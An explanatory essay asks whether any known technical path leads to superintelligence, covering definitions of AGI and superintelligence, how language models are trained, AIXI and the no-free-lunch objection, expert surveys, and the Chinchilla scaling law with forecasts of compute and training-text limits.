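# Is There a Known Technical Path to Superintelligence, and How Would Genuine Machine Intelligence Be Recognised?

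## What superintelligence means and how today's AI systems are built

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers usually distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical human across most such tasks. Many of the largest AI organisations aim to build AGI, and some researchers expect superintelligence to follow from it. Neither term has an agreed definition, and the definitions in use differ so much that people can disagree about whether a system qualifies even when they agree on everything it does.

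### Definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave an early definition of superintelligence as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". The machine must therefore surpass the cleverest individual in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

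Philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence allow for a few fields in which the system doesn't surpass humans. His late-1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The later definition doesn't mention the best humans, but a system slightly better than the average human would plainly fail it. Neither definition depends on how the system works inside.

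The term AGI first appeared in 1997, in an article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised it among computer scientists as a name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. This definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper behind the widely cited "levels of AGI". They found that all nine stressed generality to some degree, but some set no standard of performance. Performance here means how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality means how many kinds of task it can do that well. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI needs both, and their scheme grades them separately.

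| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
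| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none; a system here would be a superintelligence |

AlphaFold, in the bottom row, shows why performance alone is not enough. This DeepMind program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and Morris and colleagues judge it better at this than the world's top scientists. But it cannot review a contract or plan a budget. Even if it predicted protein shapes better than every conceivable team of biochemists, it would be no closer to doing the rest of their work, which includes deciding which protein is worth studying.

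The line between narrow and general systems is less clear than it looks in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, lists a later version of the same program, AlphaFold 3, among general-purpose systems because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as a yes-or-no property, and propose five grades of breadth instead. On any such scale, AlphaFold 3 would still rank far below a system that could do most of what people do with their minds.

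*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues), a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and since revised, sets a much higher standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The system must reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and it must finish in about a tenth of the time or less. It must do this on virtually all tasks of human interest, so the report explicitly excludes AlphaFold. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 person-years over the decade, roughly the effort of a whole research field, and the system would have about one year to do better.

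Each detail of this bar has a reason. A single AI system may run as millions of copies at once, as language models already do, so it is hard to say whether it should be compared with one person or a large group. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the group. They limit the group to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. With no limit on technology, humans could in principle match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then asking it. Ten years with 2010 equipment would not be enough to do that. They also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of humans working alongside it adds practically nothing to its results, but set this definition aside, partly because it could put the bar a good deal higher still.

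However, nobody can run this comparison in practice, because it would mean confining twenty thousand scientists with 2010 computers for a decade. Any verdict that a system had passed would rest on an estimate of what those scientists would have achieved.

### Whether such systems already exist

Researchers disagree about whether current AI meets a median-human bar for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models of that year already were AGI, because they could discuss many topics and perform many tasks. Morris and colleagues objected that breadth has to come with reliable performance, and they placed the same models at level 1. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a somewhat higher bar, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests abilities separately, based on a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into many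 narrow components, and found that the AI systems of that time lacked many of the core components. Genewein and colleagues still describe current models as "not yet general enough", but acknowledge that these models are already superhuman in many respects.

Much of this depends on how to grade uneven ability. Researchers call the abilities of present systems "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found systems that answered graduate-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in an image. A system might perform at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on seven tasks out of ten and at the 20th on the other three, which averages to about the 75th percentile. It would be at level 4 if a level requires the stated performance on most tasks, but would fail even level 2 if a level requires it on nine tasks in ten. Morris and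 colleagues expect the right proportion to be very high, though short of 100%, but decline to name a figure.

The meaning of "median human" also shifts. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with level 2 in the table, but level 2 compares a system only with adults who have the skill in question. A system that writes mediocre code outperforms the median adult, who cannot program, but may fall short of the median programmer.

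Today's AI systems surpass the best human experts in some fields but not overall. They did so in chess, Go and protein structure prediction some time ago. For more recent results, Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports that its models generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Good's definition requires superiority in every activity, so a system that is not general enough to meet the median bar cannot satisfy it. A machine that equalled experts in every field without surpassing them would be a borderline case, which Genewein and colleagues would call a form of superintelligence somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

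By the large-group bar the answer is no, since on the DeepMind account even AGI has yet to arrive. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a campaign essay from Keep the Future Human, also measures superintelligence against groups, describing it as able to perform intellectual feats that no human or collection of humans can. It describes AGI as the ten most competent people one can think of combined, which is far above any median level of human ability. A claim that AGI has arrived, or is five years off, therefore means little until the speaker says which bar they mean.

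### How developers build a current system

The AI systems in this argument are mostly large language models and the software around them. A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers call these strengths weights, or parameters, and set them through training rather than by hand.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather and clean a huge amount of text and other data, then have the network repeatedly predict the next piece of it. If the data contain the words "water boils at a hundred degrees Celsius", for example, the network might give "Celsius" a probability *p* after processing the first six words. Its error at that step is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over billions or trillions of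 examples, the network picks up whatever helps it predict, from spelling to facts to how proofs are usually structured. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for each prediction. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

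The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but much worse at doing what someone asks. Developers refine it in post-training. Some of this is further training on selected examples, such as a collection of X-ray images for a medical model. The larger change of recent years is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that were rewarded. The reward may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the correct one. With automatic checks, the model can train on a huge number of problems without a person grading its attempts. This approach is limited to fields where such checks exist, such as mathematics and coding, which are among the fields where recent systems have improved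 most.

Developers also use a cheaper technique, distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It spreads abilities quickly from one developer to another. Since it needs a stronger model to copy from, it cannot by itself make the best systems more capable.

Using a trained model is called inference. Developers have found that results on hard problems improve when the model does more computation during inference, usually by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once gave "a sugar cube" and justified it line by line. A model that reasoned first compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and correctly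 chose the coffee bean. Longer chains take more computation and do not always help, since some are repetitive or irrelevant. Up to about 2024, gains came mainly from larger models and more pretraining. Since then, a growing share has come from post-training and from computation during inference, known as inference-time compute.

A model on its own only turns input into output. To make an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, developers add software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a file store or a programming environment. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. Developers call this software scaffolding, or a harness when they use it to test a model. A model is therefore different from the system built around it.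 GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another.

An AI system's weights normally stay fixed while it works. An agent can spend a week on a project and keep notes in a file, but its network is the same on the last day as on the first. When developers want lasting changes, they run another round of fine-tuning or attach a database of recent facts. A human employee's brain, by contrast, changes during the work. This difference matters for the definitions above because Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills, and people disagree about whether reading one's own notes counts as learning.

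### Benchmarks and the two questions

Developers and outside researchers track progress mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain several hundred mathematics problems and score a system by the percentage it gets right. Benchmarks allow systems to be compared, but a score directly measures performance only on the tasks in the set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in tests than in practice, sometimes because the test questions were in their training data.

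None of the definitions of AGI or superintelligence comes with a finished test. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark. They pointed out that with any future benchmark, testers could show that a system is not an AGI just by finding things that people can typically do and it cannot, but to show that it is one, they would have to keep inventing new tasks until the remaining failures were too odd to matter. About two and a half years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, still reported a lack of empirical grounding and proposed a catalogue of human cognitive abilities as a first step towards supplying it.

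This raises the questions of whether anyone knows a technical route from systems built in this way to superintelligence, and what evidence would show that a system has real general intelligence and not only higher test scores. The first question depends on the second. Someone who says that more computation, or AI that improves AI, will lead to superintelligence is predicting what a future system will be like. Nobody can tell whether the route leads there unless people can say what they would observe in that system and why that would be evidence of superintelligence.

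## What it means to know a technical path

People can know a technical path to very different degrees. An engineer who knows how to build a bridge can calculate the load it will bear before construction starts. A baker who has found that longer kneading makes better bread also knows something useful, but cannot say in advance where the improvement will stop. When one person claims to know the path to superintelligence and another says that nobody does, they often have different degrees of knowledge in mind. It helps to separate five:

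1. Possible in principle: no known law of nature or mathematics rules the goal out.
2. Specified but unrunnable: someone has defined exactly a system that would reach the goal, but no physical computer could run it.
3. An improving recipe: repeating or enlarging a known procedure gives better results on a steady trend, and nobody knows where the trend ends.
4. Demonstrated parts: there is a complete plan, and each component has worked somewhere, though not yet all together.
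5. A calculable design: engineers can work out how well the thing will perform before they build it.

A technology need not pass through these in order. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and engineers improved on it for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of the maximum efficiency of such engines in 1824. Steam power was an improving recipe all that time, but it still transformed industry. So a field can make a lot of progress with methods it does not understand well.

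### The atomic bomb, fusion and brain emulation

The atomic bomb went from possible in principle to something close to a calculable design in about six years. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had found that each split released more than one new neutron, which made a chain reaction conceivable. Many physicists still doubted that anyone could build a bomb. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a pound of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough to explode. The true figure for a bare sphere is around fifty kilograms, roughly a hundred times as much. But their calculation depended on quantities that physicists could measure, and better measurements corrected the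 answer.

Enrico Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and factories in Tennessee separated the uranium. By 1945 the designers trusted their calculations for the uranium bomb enough that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test. They were less confident in their calculations for the plutonium bomb. Measurements in 1944 had shown that plutonium from reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for the original design, and the replacement, which crushed a plutonium core with explosives, needed a test. Physicists at the test site bet on the size of the explosion, and their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, compared with an actual yield of about 20,000 tons.

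Controlled fusion, the joining of light nuclei to produce power, has taken much longer even though physicists know what they have to achieve. In 1955 John Lawson worked out how hot and dense a fuel must be, and how long it must hold its heat, to release more energy than it loses. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, the best machines raised the product of these three quantities more than a thousandfold. Progress then slowed because the next step needed a far larger machine. The designers of that machine, ITER in France, used a formula fitted to smaller machines to predict how well it would hold heat, much as AI developers extrapolate from smaller models. ITER is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but in 2024 the project delayed the start of operation with its full fuel mixture to 2039. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in the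 United States delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules out, but its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

Fusion power is therefore an improving recipe with many demonstrated parts and a published threshold. But no formula gives the amount of computation, or the prediction error, at which an AI model would become superintelligent.

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a human brain in software. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the steps in a 2008 roadmap: scan a brain in fine detail, translate the scan into a working model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a computer. Human brains exist, so the goal looks possible in principle unless thought depends on physics that no computer can simulate, as Roger Penrose has suggested. An emulation would start at about the level of the person scanned. Reaching superintelligence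 would take more, such as running the emulation much faster or running many cooperating copies.

Scanning has advanced furthest. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project completed a map for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of that mouse sample.

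Translation is the weak step. A wiring map shows which cells connect, but it does not fully show how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change with experience. This is one reason decades of work on the worm have not produced a simulation that reproduces all its behaviour. Work on the fly has partly succeeded. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a much simplified model of its whole brain and used it to predict which neurons respond to taste and trigger feeding. Whole brain emulation has a complete list of steps, but it is not yet a plan made of demonstrated parts, because nobody has demonstrated the translation step for any brain.

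### An ideal agent that no computer can run

Superintelligence does already have an exact specification. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of the DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a score for the intelligence of any agent:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, returns an observation and a reward after each action, so it defines both a world and a task. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that their total never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple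 environments more weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The agent's score, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the sum of its weighted expected rewards over all environments.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. An agent that earned 0.5 in each would score about 0.079. A specialist that earned a perfect 1 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score only about 0.001, so breadth usually raises the score. But an agent that earned 0.7 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two would score about 0.088, more than the first agent, because the simplest environment has most of the weight.

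Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, giving more weight to simpler ones. After each observation, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened and less to the others. If a light has gone on and off ten times, "it alternates forever" and "it alternates ten times and then stays off" fit equally well, but the second needs a longer program and so gets less weight. AIXI then calculates the reward it can expect from every possible course of action, averaged over its hypotheses. It takes the first step of the best one and repeats the process. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because this calculation leads it to try unfamiliar actions when the information is likely to bring more reward later, and to stop once more information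 is unlikely to help.

No computer can run this procedure. To find every program that fits its observations, AIXI would have to determine which programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in all cases. Hutter also defined a computable version, which uses only programs up to a fixed length and stops each after a fixed time, but each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. With a limit of 100 bits, about as much information as thirteen typed characters, it would have to check some 10³⁰ programs before each action. At a billion billion programs a second, that would take about 40,000 years. Researchers have built cruder approximations that learn simple games, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that practical algorithms that scale up remain elusive. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build a modern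 engine.

The mathematics proves that no agent can have a higher average reward than AIXI across these environments with these weights. AIXI won't necessarily do best in each environment, and a program built for chess may well beat it at chess. The result also makes it coherent to talk about one agent being more generally intelligent than another, on a scale with a maximum. It doesn't prove that any machine of a practical size can get near that maximum, or that training a neural network leads towards it.

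Even the maximum depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program varies from one language to another. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some choices would make AIXI behave very badly, and that the Legg-Hutter score is subjective because it also depends on the language. Genewein and colleagues recognise that the choice may matter in practice and suggest collecting as much data as possible from environments that people care about. They also mention the objection that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one.

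### The "no free lunch" objection

Some critics argue that superintelligence is impossible in principle. They often appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search and optimisation in 1997. According to these theorems, any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

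A small example shows why. A program sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to guess the third. All eight sequences, from 000 to 111, are equally likely. Whatever the first two digits are, one of the two remaining sequences ends in 0 and the other in 1, so every rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight cases, whether or not it looks for patterns.

Critics draw a broader principle from the theorem. They say that each improvement in a mind for some problems makes it worse at others, and that specialists will always beat a generalist in their specialties. They compare this to evolution, where no organism could outcompete every other species in every habitat, because the traits that suit it to a hot vent on the ocean floor make it less fit elsewhere.

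The main reply is that the real world is not a random sample of all possible problems. In the example, suppose that 000 and 111 each have a probability of one in four, while the other six sequences share the remaining half equally. The rule "repeat the second digit" is then right two times in three, and the opposite rule one time in three. The world has many such regularities, including physical laws that hold from day to day. Most possible sequences, however, have no pattern, and fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than twenty bits. The theorems give all sequences equal weight, while the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ in the Legg-Hutter score gives more weight to regular environments, which is why some agents can do better than others on that score.

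The objection would also imply that humans are no more intelligent than lizards. Averaged over all possible problems, a human does no better than a lizard or a random number generator, yet humans outperform lizards at an enormous range of tasks that matter to humans. Evolution produced that difference, and the theorems don't rule out a similar difference between humans and a more capable system.

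The broader principle has more force because trade-offs are real. Genewein and colleagues note that the assumptions that help a system learn efficiently usually also limit its best possible performance across very varied tasks, and that more computation cannot remove these limits. But the objection succeeds only if those limits lie near human level, and the theorems don't imply that they do. Most definitions of superintelligence compare a system with people, so a system could qualify even if it lost to a specialised chess program, and it could also run that program itself.

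### The claim that nobody knows a path

The claim that nobody knows a technical path to superintelligence combines four premises:

1. Present methods, enlarged, will not be enough.
2. Researchers have not yet found working solutions for some of the missing parts.
3. No theory lets anyone calculate a system's general ability from its design.
4. No other approach, such as whole brain emulation, is further along.

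If all four premises hold, nobody has a calculable design or a complete set of demonstrated parts. Superintelligence could still be possible, and present methods could still be improving and might supply most of what a later method needs. Many people hold only a weaker version of the first premise, that nobody can show that present methods will be enough. This weaker version describes an improving recipe with an unknown endpoint.

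The best-known evidence for the stronger version is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered current approaches in general, not just the language models in the headline. The survey did not cover superintelligence, though someone who doubts that scaling will produce AGI presumably also doubts that it will produce superintelligence, which is a higher bar.

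The sample also calls for caution. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, so the survey mostly reflects the views of people outside the companies that train the largest models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer, so the 76% is not a share of all 475, as TechSpot reported. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions lay between these, the 76% would represent between about 110 and 200 people, probably those most interested in the subject.

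Other answers suggest what these researchers think is missing. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and rules. The doubts about scaling did not extend to the goal itself. The AAAI chapter on embodied AI reports no apparent intrinsic obstacle to agents with human-level performance "or beyond", and suggests that the field may already have some or most of the building blocks.

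AAAI published its results in March 2025, and "current AI approaches" have changed since then. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. They also list an AI-built proof about the equations of fluid flow among recent results. A respondent who had pictured larger models trained mainly on more text might answer differently today. Still, the DeepMind report describes a "relatively broad consensus" that even the newer combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools is insufficient for human-level AGI. It offers no survey to support this, but the claim is somewhat credible because it comes from a company with strong reasons to want these methods to work.

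Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared to say the opposite in January 2025. He wrote on his blog that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence, but he did not claim that the company knew how to build it.

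The best reason to take Altman at his word is that developers see results before anyone else does. OpenAI had recently shown large gains from training models to reason at length, and it may have had unpublished evidence that the gains would continue. But the post contained no design, no list of demonstrated parts and no calculation that an outsider could check. The public evidence showed only that OpenAI's methods were improving, while Altman was confident that they would lead to AGI. His claim is compatible with the AAAI result because he did not say that scaling alone would produce AGI. According to DeepMind, AGI has still not arrived, but that does not refute him either, because he gave no date.

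Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, are unsure whether big obstacles remain on the path to it. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "It isn't clear" and describes the field as "flying blind". It says that minor adjustments to present techniques might be enough, or might produce AI that can build better AI, but that the field might instead need new insights as important as those behind AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current wave of AI. So Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone has a calculable design and leave open whether the present recipe reaches superintelligence. They still expect researchers to overcome any remaining obstacles, because the field has overcome many before and now has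 far more people and money.

This argument shows why not knowing the path to superintelligence is little reason to think it is far away. It is weaker as a prediction, because a list of obstacles that researchers have overcome leaves out the ones they haven't. Fusion researchers, for example, have also overcome many obstacles but have not yet built a commercial power plant.

### DeepMind's verdict and four routes

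Genewein and colleagues come closest to assessing the premises one by one. They name several missing parts, including much longer working memory, learning that continues after training, and reliable decisions in interactive settings. They treat these parts, each of which many researchers are working on, as extensions of the present approach. They can therefore call today's methods insufficient for AGI and also argue that "the current AI paradigm" might reach superintelligence, because they count extensions that nobody has finished as part of that paradigm.

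The argument for this possibility is based on AIXI. A model's pretraining error on a text, measured with base-2 logarithms, equals the number of bits needed to store the text using the model's predictions. For example, a word with a predicted probability of one in eight takes three bits. A model that predicts better can therefore compress better, and AIXI contains the ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a vast range of text approximates that predictor with limited resources, and that reinforcement learning and planning software might supply the decision-making. On this view, the present approach could reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers".

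They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". The theory describes an ideal with unlimited computation and doesn't predict how close a network of a given size, trained on a given amount of data, will come to it. The arguments strengthen the case that superintelligence is possible in principle and give a reason to take the current approach seriously, but they don't provide a design for building it.

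The report then sets out four routes, which could run in parallel:

- Scaling: more computation, larger models and more data. It is unclear how much ability each increase will bring.
- Algorithmic paradigm shifts: new architectures or ways of learning, which are very hard to predict.
- Groups of AI systems: large numbers of AGI systems that together achieve much more than any one of them could. Researchers understand little about how such groups behave.
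- Recursive improvement: AI that speeds up AI research. There is no precedent from which to tell whether this would accelerate or die away.

All four start from AGI, so none of them explains how to reach AGI from present systems. Scaling is the only one with enough past data for researchers to fit a forecasting model.

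## Scaling up present methods, and what critics say they lack

Forecasts about scaling use scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A scaling law estimates a model's prediction error from its size and the amount of training data. Developers use these laws to plan expensive runs, and proponents of scaling cite them as evidence that larger models will keep improving.

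### The Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their errors:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, the average of −log *p* over all the tokens a model predicts, using natural logarithms. A token is a word or part of a word. $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens in training. $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can be sure which word follows "my favourite colour is". The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$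 set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

The published constants are $E$ = 1.69, $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $\alpha$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the loss falls to about 1.81. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so the second model needs a hundred times as much computation. The avoidable error halves, from about 0.25 to 0.12, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

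A small change in average prediction error can hide a large change in ability, because most tokens are either easy for any model or impossible to predict. A model that learns to do a long calculation correctly may improve its prediction of only one number on a page.

The law also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published an earlier law in 2020, which implied that developers should spend most of any increase in computation on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, with the same amount of computation that DeepMind had used for its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters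 and trained on four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

The constants were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula, getting $E$ = 1.8172, $A$ = 482.01, $B$ = 2085.43, $\alpha$ = 0.3478 and $\beta$ = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their exponents too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the lead authors later confirmed.

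| | Published constants | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor ($E$) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two fits nearly agree about a model of Chinchilla's size, which is only about four times larger than the biggest models in the data, but they conflict at larger sizes. For the larger model, the published constants predict a loss slightly below $E$, the replication's estimate of a perfect predictor's loss. That estimate has a standard error of 0.03, but the comparison still shows how uncertain the remaining room for improvement is.

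The practical advice has held up better. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla and the results of two other methods in the original paper. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the model sizes in the data and found that the main results held even when the errors were sizeable.

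### From prediction error to ability

The argument that scaling up will lead to superintelligence needs another step, because the scaling law predicts loss and no accepted law relates loss to general ability. Even Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher was uneven. It did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others it jumped suddenly, varied erratically, rose and then fell, showed no trend or got worse. Small experimental details also mattered. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell with scale in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's, although both groups had trained models on some of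 the same data. One difference between the experiments was the number of answer choices.

Evidence also suggests that loss is a good guide to ability under the right conditions. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have about the same abilities when their pretraining data are the same, even if their sizes and designs differ. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. But it also reported a task on which earlier models had got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls predicting task performance reliably "a challenge".

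Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, with models much smaller than today's best, so the 39% figure may not apply to leading systems. But a scaling law for general ability would need a measure of general ability, and researchers have not agreed on one. Scaling laws therefore support the claim that larger models will predict text better, while the claim that they will become superintelligent depends on extrapolating from experience with particular tasks.

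### How fast computation is growing

Even with a perfect scaling law, developers would need the computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts gains from better algorithms as extra hardware, grows 11.25-fold each year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). They round this down to ten and warn that the real rate could be much higher or lower.

- The factor of 1.5 is the yearly growth in computation per dollar. It is the most certain of the three because it continues a trend of about six decades.
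- The factor of 2.5 is the yearly growth in spending on computing hardware over the past decade.
- The factor of 3 is the yearly improvement in algorithms. Researchers measured how much less computation it takes to match AlexNet's 2012 performance at recognising images. Studies of language models found similar or faster improvement, but over shorter periods.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the hundredfold increase in the Chinchilla example would take two years. A decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but spending would have to grow 2.5 times a year throughout, which is unlikely. It would end up about 9,500 times higher. If a system cost $500 million to develop, its successor ten years later would cost almost $5 trillion, roughly what Germany produces in a year. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute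 by 4.5 a year, or by about three million in a decade.

The factor for algorithms measures how much less computation developers need to repeat an old result. It doesn't show that the reduction would be the same for a problem no system has solved. Hardware also has limits. In very large systems, chips can spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

### The limit on human-written text

Larger models also need more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that 22,500 times Gopher's computation would be best used to train a model with 10 trillion parameters on about 216 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, after adjusting for quality and repetition. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, starting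 from Gopher's publication at the end of 2021, developers would reach the 22,500-fold increase in early 2029. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up this text between 2026 and 2032.

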